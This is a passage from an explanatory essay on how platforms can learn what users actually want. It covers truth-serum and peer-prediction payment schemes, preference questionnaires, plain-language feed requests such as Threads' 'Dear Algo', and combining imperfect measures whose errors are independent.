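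Real people don't reason like this, but the scheme has worked in experiments. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of them made up. People who knew that the highest truth-serum scores would win $25 claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes and about as many of the real ones. They did so even when the researchers also paid them ten cents for every item they claimed to know. In another experiment, people who received truth-serum payments without any explanation gradually stopped claiming to recognise the fakes. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* reports more honest answers in large surveys where the researchers knew roughly what the honest distribution should be. In a marketing survey, the payments also changed people's answers, but nobody could tell whether the new answers were truer.

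Questions about taste raise the same difficulty, though in theory the truth serum can handle it. *Collective Revelation* gives the example of asking whether people prefer red or white wine. The proof assumes that everyone knows how common each preference is likely to be, which is a strong assumption for an obscure film.

Peer prediction needs one person's opinion to be evidence about another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that if the two are unrelated, giving the same answer every time pays at least as well as honesty. Film tastes are only weakly related, and a fan of action films and a fan of romantic comedies can both be honest and disagree about nearly everything. Miller and colleagues suggest using collaborative filtering to predict how each type of rater would respond. But the filter learns from ratings people have already posted, so if those aren't honest, the payments will be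 wrong too. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) lists differences in raters' taste and judgement among the most important problems left to solve. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) studies schemes that collect only the rating and have little information about what raters believe, and these can't give everyone a reason to be honest.

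*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) points out that raters can also coordinate on a cue that takes no effort to get, instead of rating truthfully. On a film site, that cue might be the lead actor's fame or the displayed average score, and people who all followed it could earn as much as people who watched the film and thought about it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory research in which participants didn't always tell the truth, though the experimenters had told them only the payoffs, not that honesty was a good strategy.

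The kettle example shows why people might not learn from experience to be honest. The other buyer is pleased 54% of the time, and in those cases the disappointed buyer would have scored better by lying. Honesty scores better on average only because a lie loses more when it fails than it gains when it works. Miller and colleagues recognise that people may not trust the system, and suggest having outside experts vouch for it.

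Even a payment scheme that everyone trusted would reward people for answering the question as other raters understand it. If most members of a film site rate merit instead of enjoyment, the payments will encourage accurate reports of merit. Such schemes are better suited to products like kettles, for which merit and personal satisfaction differ less.

### Describing what you want

A rating applies to one item, and the platform has to guess the reasons for it. Asking about the reasons can work better. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) gave 518 online workers one of four questionnaires and then asked them to bookmark articles and images that interested them. One questionnaire asked people to rate 12 sample items. Another, called TellY, asked which qualities and activities they liked, what inspired them and what their current goals were, with options such as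 "rustic", "cooking" and "budget smarter".

TellY's answers predicted the bookmarks better than the sample ratings did, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.34 against 0.30. TellY also took less time, with a median of 38 seconds against 55. Yet participants thought their ratings of sample items would be more informative, so people may be poor judges of which questions reveal their tastes. The study scored predictions of what people bookmarked a few minutes later, not what they enjoyed reading.

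Using preferences that people express in their own words was still an open problem in 2020, but language models have since made it practical. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows users what its AI predicts they want to see in Reels and lets them say what they do and don't want, according to Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me*. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced a similar feature for the social network Threads in February 2026. A user writes a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they would like to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. The feature launched in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

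Plain language can express preferences that a star rating can't. A member could ask for serious documentaries at weekends and nothing demanding on weeknights, or say that they loved a film about famine but don't want another one this month. People who now ignore songs they like, to avoid getting too many similar ones, could instead tell the platform that they like a song but don't want many more like it.

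A "Dear Algo" request is a public post, and other users can repost it to apply the same preferences to their own feeds. This brings back the audience effect in a strong form. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip may prefer to be seen asking for science news. Instagram's version uses a menu instead of a post, which should make it easier to be frank. Meta's announcement of "Dear Algo" includes no evidence on whether people liked their feeds better afterwards. A platform could test this by delaying some requests at random and asking both groups how much they enjoyed their feeds, without mentioning the request.

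In the ten-coin study, people's stated wishes favoured high-quality sources more than their reactions did, and a written request may well lean the same way even if it is private. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that both preferences and free text mix people's values with other things, such as passing fads and social pressure, and give a system no structure for telling them apart. They prefer what they call thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person. An assistant might learn, for example, that someone who asks about health cares about vitality rather than living as long as possible. They concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

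### Another proxy?

The general objection to all these methods is that they replace one proxy with another. Survey answers, worded ratings and written requests are all behaviour on a platform, and each can become a worse measure of private utility once the platform optimises for it. Edelman and colleagues add that a system could ask about endless comparisons, so choosing among them already requires a theory of what people value. Even choosing between "Will you return?" and "Was it worth your time?" requires such a theory.

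But several imperfect measures can be much more useful than one if they have different errors. In the earlier catalogue of 100 items with moderate rating errors, the top-rated item was worth 2.01 on average and the best one 2.51. If the platform adds a survey whose errors are as large as the ratings' but independent of them, and ranks items by the average of the two scores, the top item is worth about 2.22. This falls to 2.10 if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, and if they are identical the survey adds nothing.

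The benefit is greater when a few items are badly overrated. In the earlier example with one such film in 100, a platform that relied on ratings nearly always picked it. If the platform also had an accurate survey, ranking by the lower of the two scores would avoid the mistake entirely.

A measure can also serve as a check, but only while the platform keeps it out of the ranking. In the 100-item catalogue, the top-ranked item had an average rating of 3.13. Survey scores not used to choose it would average 2.01, and the difference would show the platform how much of its apparent success was luck. Garg and Johari used rehiring as a similar check, since the marketplace didn't ask clients to rehire anyone.

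Combining measures helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Someone who is embarrassed about loving silly comedies may rate them low, deny in a survey that such films match their interests, and leave them out of a written request. All three measures would then be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would make the platform more confident in the wrong answer. The viewing record would show that the person watches these comedies, but it would show the same if they wanted to watch fewer. The platform can't determine by cross-checking which explanation to act on.
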